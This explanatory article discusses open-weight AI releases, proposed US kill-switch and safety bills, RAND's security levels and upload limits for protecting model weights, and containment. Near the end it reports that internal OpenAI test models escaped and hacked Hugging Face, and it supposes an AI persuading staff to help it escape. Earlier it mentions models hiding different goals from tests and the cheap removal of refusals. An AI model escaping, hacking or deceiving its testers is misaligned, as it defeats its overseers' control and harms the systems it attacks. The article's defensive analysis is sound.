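His first reason has held up better. Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the leading closed models. If American companies stopped releasing weights, anyone who wanted a capable model to alter could still download Kimi. An American release also adds less risk when Kimi is already available, at least until American open-weight models overtake the Chinese ones.

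Kapoor and colleagues make a fuller case for open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. Developers can adapt one to a language that the original company neglected. Researchers can look inside an open model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models, which makes old results impossible to check. Some research also needs a model without safeguards. One group simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have refused to write.

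They also care about who decides what a model may output. With a closed model, one company decides for all its users, and more and more of what people read and learn comes through such models. Harris made almost the same complaint about open release. In a statement quoted by the Press Herald, he said Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Both complaints are fair, because a company with a closed model controls what its users can do, and a company that releases weights exposes everyone to the consequences, including people who never agreed to the risk.

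Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits have limits. Some research needs the training data, which companies often withhold even when they release the weights. Open models may increase competition among businesses that build on them, but they are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make the chips.

AI safety research has benefited too. Palisade could test Llama 2's safeguards only because Meta had released the weights, and nearly all the research on making refusals harder to remove has also depended on released weights. These models are useful to researchers and to the hospital because they can be changed, but any release that allows this also lets a criminal remove the refusals.

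### Red lines

Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would reconsider releasing weights if AI systems get "close to the level of superintelligence." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters after the meeting that some future models might not be suitable for open release. So Ladish and Zuckerberg agree that there is a point beyond which companies shouldn't release weights, but they disagree about who should decide where it is, and when. Zuckerberg left it to Meta to decide later, while Ladish wants the government to set compulsory limits in advance.

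As an example of a red line, Ladish told Filan that a company has already gone too far if its AI systems can do the research to build a successor more than twice as good without humans. He wants everyone to stop before that happens, until they can secure the systems and have a plan. He said the government would need an "off switch or an emergency brake" for this. He thought AGI might be ten years away or only two, and that even a 10% chance of it arriving in two years justified running the leading companies more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology business.

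Ladish didn't claim to know where the other lines belong. He wanted a panel of leading researchers to work them out in public, and he wanted it to include Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of existential risk whom he said he disliked. He also wanted tests of how well developers understand their models, because a model can behave well in every test and still be pursuing a different goal. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, had told him that they couldn't yet define what it would mean to understand one. He asked them for "a really bad metric" to start with.

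In 2024 Ladish summed up the existing rules as "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." The federal government has acted since then, but most of its measures are voluntary or only proposed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but Fortune (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. In July, after an OpenAI model hacked into outside systems, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). By mid-September a kill switch bill was also on the way in the Senate, along with a proposal to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals.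 That same week Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups urged senators to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

Three more detailed bills were before Congress by 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

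| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Not directly addressed |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Not directly addressed |

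The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Ladish asked for. It would let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight," which Hashim and colleagues read as the power to ban fully automated AI research. Ladish's example of a red line was nearly the same, but he wanted it fixed beforehand, whereas officials could choose whether to impose this one and might never do so. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, defends those powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

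An emergency brake works on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models the check has to come before release, as it would under the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills. Even then, an American regulator would have no direct way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights in China.

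## How well are the most capable models' weights protected from theft?

In 2024 Ladish thought the leading AI companies could keep out most opportunistic hackers and many criminals, but not a capable state. Anthropic has since described stronger defences against thieves who don't work for a government. Nobody could stop the most capable states with the tools available in 2024, and outsiders have little way of telling how close any company has come since.

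### What a thief gets

Ladish compared model weights with the plans for the F-35 fighter jet, which he said China had stolen. The plans were useful, but building an aircraft from them takes factories and much unwritten know-how. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable hardware. Filan suggested that they were more like stolen credit card numbers, though nobody can cancel a copied file the way a bank can cancel a card.

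The thief also avoids most of the cost, which is in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens with a finished model costs less than half a cent.

A thief can also cheaply remove the model's refusals, and a thief who is behind in a race has reason to remove any other safeguard that slows the system down.

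### RAND's five levels

Ladish described the companies' security using the five levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2023 interim report. RAND announced the final report in its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), on 30 May, a month after the interview came out.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | One measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
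| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network |

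RAND's interim report already had the five levels. When it came out, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* put the number of ways to steal weights at about 40, and the final count was 38. The methods range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

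Ladish was waiting for the final report, hoping its list of measures at each level would show how far existing practice fell short. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly because a state may have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. It concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible."

RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

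### The companies in 2024

Ladish estimated from conversations with people in the industry that the leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. He expected Anthropic to reach SL3 that year, which he called "amazing." He couldn't name any organisation that was clearly at SL5. He thought some intelligence agencies and defence companies were probably at SL4, and a few might be higher.

Ladish used Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into several large technology companies in about 2022, as his point of comparison. It stole employee records and graphics card manufacturing information from Nvidia, and source code from Microsoft. He thought it had also got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. He told Filan that the group was much less capable than most state hackers. He also considered Microsoft better prepared than most companies, so a young AI company had little reason to feel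 safe.

Ladish doesn't know exactly what the best state hackers can do, but a company that might lose its weights to Lapsus$ would surely lose them to a state that tried hard enough. Once a company can reliably stop criminal groups like Lapsus$, he would need to know much more about state hackers to say whether it could stop them too.

### Why companies hold back

Strict security makes ordinary work slow and unpleasant, so Ladish didn't think the companies were lazy. To protect someone's phone from a leading state, for example, he would start by removing their email, Facebook and most other apps. Protecting weights from spies might mean working in an isolated building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has joked about a future data centre next to a nuclear power plant and a bunker. Researchers who can earn millions of dollars a year probably don't want to move to a secure facility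 in the desert, and a company that insists on it may lose them to a less careful competitor.

A company also wouldn't bear most of the damage from a theft. Ladish compared AI companies to startups, which often neglect security for the sensible reason that they are more likely to fail from a lack of customers than from a hack. OpenAI once accidentally let users see the titles of other people's chats, and Ladish thought this hadn't hurt its business at all.

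Ladish thought OpenAI would survive even the theft of GPT-4's weights. The thief could launch a competing service, probably outside the United States, but OpenAI would still have the engineers to train its next model. Filan pointed out that if North Korea stole the weights, OpenAI might lose no revenue, because it probably had no customers there. The rest of the world could still be much worse off. A company therefore has some reason to spend money on protecting its weights, but less than the public would want it to have.

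### Break-ins nobody notices

Ladish's only note for the interview was "security epistemology," the problem of knowing whether security works. An engineer who keeps a website running can measure how often it goes down, but when Ladish added protections at Anthropic, he had no similar way to tell whether they worked. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment, so defenders learn what those gangs can do, but a spy who copies a file and leaves may never be detected.

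Ladish gave two reasons to think that many state break-ins stay hidden. Leaked documents from the US National Security Agency revealed successful attacks that the targets had never disclosed and, in many cases, had apparently never noticed. He also had a researcher list every publicly known Chinese state break-in of 2023, and the list was only two pages long. This is weak evidence, since the list would also be short if there had been few break-ins. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

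### How much is left to invent

Despite all this, Ladish was more hopeful about security than about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He said that people know how to secure computers and that the research still needed is of a familiar kind, whereas nobody knows whether alignment can be solved. He guessed that Google's top security staff could supply about 70% of what a leading AI company needs, with the other 30% requiring new research, and that security staff at an ordinary company might supply 20%, though he called this "a pretty wild guess."

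Money alone wouldn't be enough, he added, because a company also has to find and recognise the few people with the right experience.

The final RAND report supports the main point, though not the exact percentages. RAND says that companies would need to develop several of the SL5 measures, but it left out any that depend on novel research. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is using it, but this was not yet ready for everyday use in mid-2024. RAND also expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and that some of the work would take years. Even if the problem is solvable, a state may decide that the companies' weights are worth a major operation before they have solved it.

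### Weights or source code?

Ladish thought source code was probably even more important to protect than weights. He most feared that a thief would build a more powerful system than the one they stole, which requires knowing how the company trains its models. Code is also harder to guard, because the files are far smaller and many more employees need to read and change them.

Filan objected that someone who steals only the code still has to pay for the computing to train a model, whereas stolen weights are already trained.

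In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues studied how to protect the methods and know-how behind better AI, whether in code, documents or people's heads. They agree with Ladish that such knowledge is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an employee can give away a valuable idea in a phone call.

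They see merit both in the view that weights are worth more to a thief and in the view that training methods are. A thief can use weights immediately. Using a training method takes enough processors, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply the method to every model they build afterwards. A criminal would therefore usually be better off with the weights, while a government or company with its own AI programme might prefer the methods.

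Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing as the leaders. At the strictest security level Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, employees could not work remotely on the most sensitive methods and might have to live on site, an arrangement similar to Ladish's desert facility.

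### Limiting what can leave

The weights' large size gives defenders one advantage. In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed capping the amount of data that can leave a data centre, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Ladish recommended the idea to Filan. If the cable out of the building has limited capacity, even a hacker who controls every computer inside can't send the weights out faster than the cable allows.

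The shortest time a theft can take is the size of the file divided by the cap. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte a second:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}.$$

That gives the company three weeks to notice. At the same speed, 100 megabytes of source code would be gone in 100 seconds.

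A cap on outgoing data also has to leave room for answers to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimate that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day, or nearly 12 megabytes a second. A cap that allowed that much text would let a thief copy out the 2-terabyte model in two days.

Greenblatt suggested compressing the text before it leaves. The company would put a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, and the better its predictions, the less data has to cross. Rinberg and colleagues tried this on real chatbot conversations and shrank the text to about a tenth of its size. The company could then make the cap ten times tighter, so stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about 20 days. They also tested a more extreme method,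 in which the weaker model writes the answer and sends the stronger one yes-or-no questions about it. This could extend the time to many months, but it doesn't yet work reliably.

These times assume the thief uses the whole allowance. That would block every customer's answers, which somebody would surely notice, so a thief trying to stay hidden would have to go more slowly.

Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that his proposed limits would cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought they would disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

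Even a perfect cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, or protect a less secure copy stored elsewhere. A hacker could also secretly run the model on the company's own machines without taking the weights.

### Containing an AI system

Some of the same precautions would help contain an AI system that tried to escape. A company can require several people to approve sensitive actions, restrict what each account can reach, and watch for unusual activity by people or models. Ladish thought companies were neglecting the risk of persuasion. A human spy is unlikely to talk several colleagues into helping, but an AI system that had worked with them for months might. The escape that came to light in July 2026 involved hacking instead. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI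 revealed that models from its internal testing were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Security since 2024

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had strengthened the protections around its weights under its own ASL-3 standard. The new measures include limits on outgoing data, controls on the software employees can run, and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, but both are mainly about attackers other than states. If the two are roughly equivalent, Ladish's forecast that Anthropic would reach SL3 in 2024 was only a few months out. That equivalence is very uncertain, because a list of measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

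Anthropic expected the limits on outgoing data to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights without detection, which implies that the limits were also unfinished.

OpenAI told VentureBeat in 2023 that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models only through its own service, so that the weights and source code "remain controlled." This restriction keeps customers from downloading the weights, but it doesn't show which hackers OpenAI could keep out. No public evidence seems to settle which of RAND's security levels any leading company has reached.

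There seems to be no confirmed case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known losses are leaks. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. If Ladish is right about how often break-ins by states go unnoticed, the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

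Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions, which is called distillation. In September 2026 US security agencies warned that six Chinese AI firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the answers leave as ordinary customer traffic. The firms may have chosen distillation because the weights were too hard to steal, or just because it was easier.
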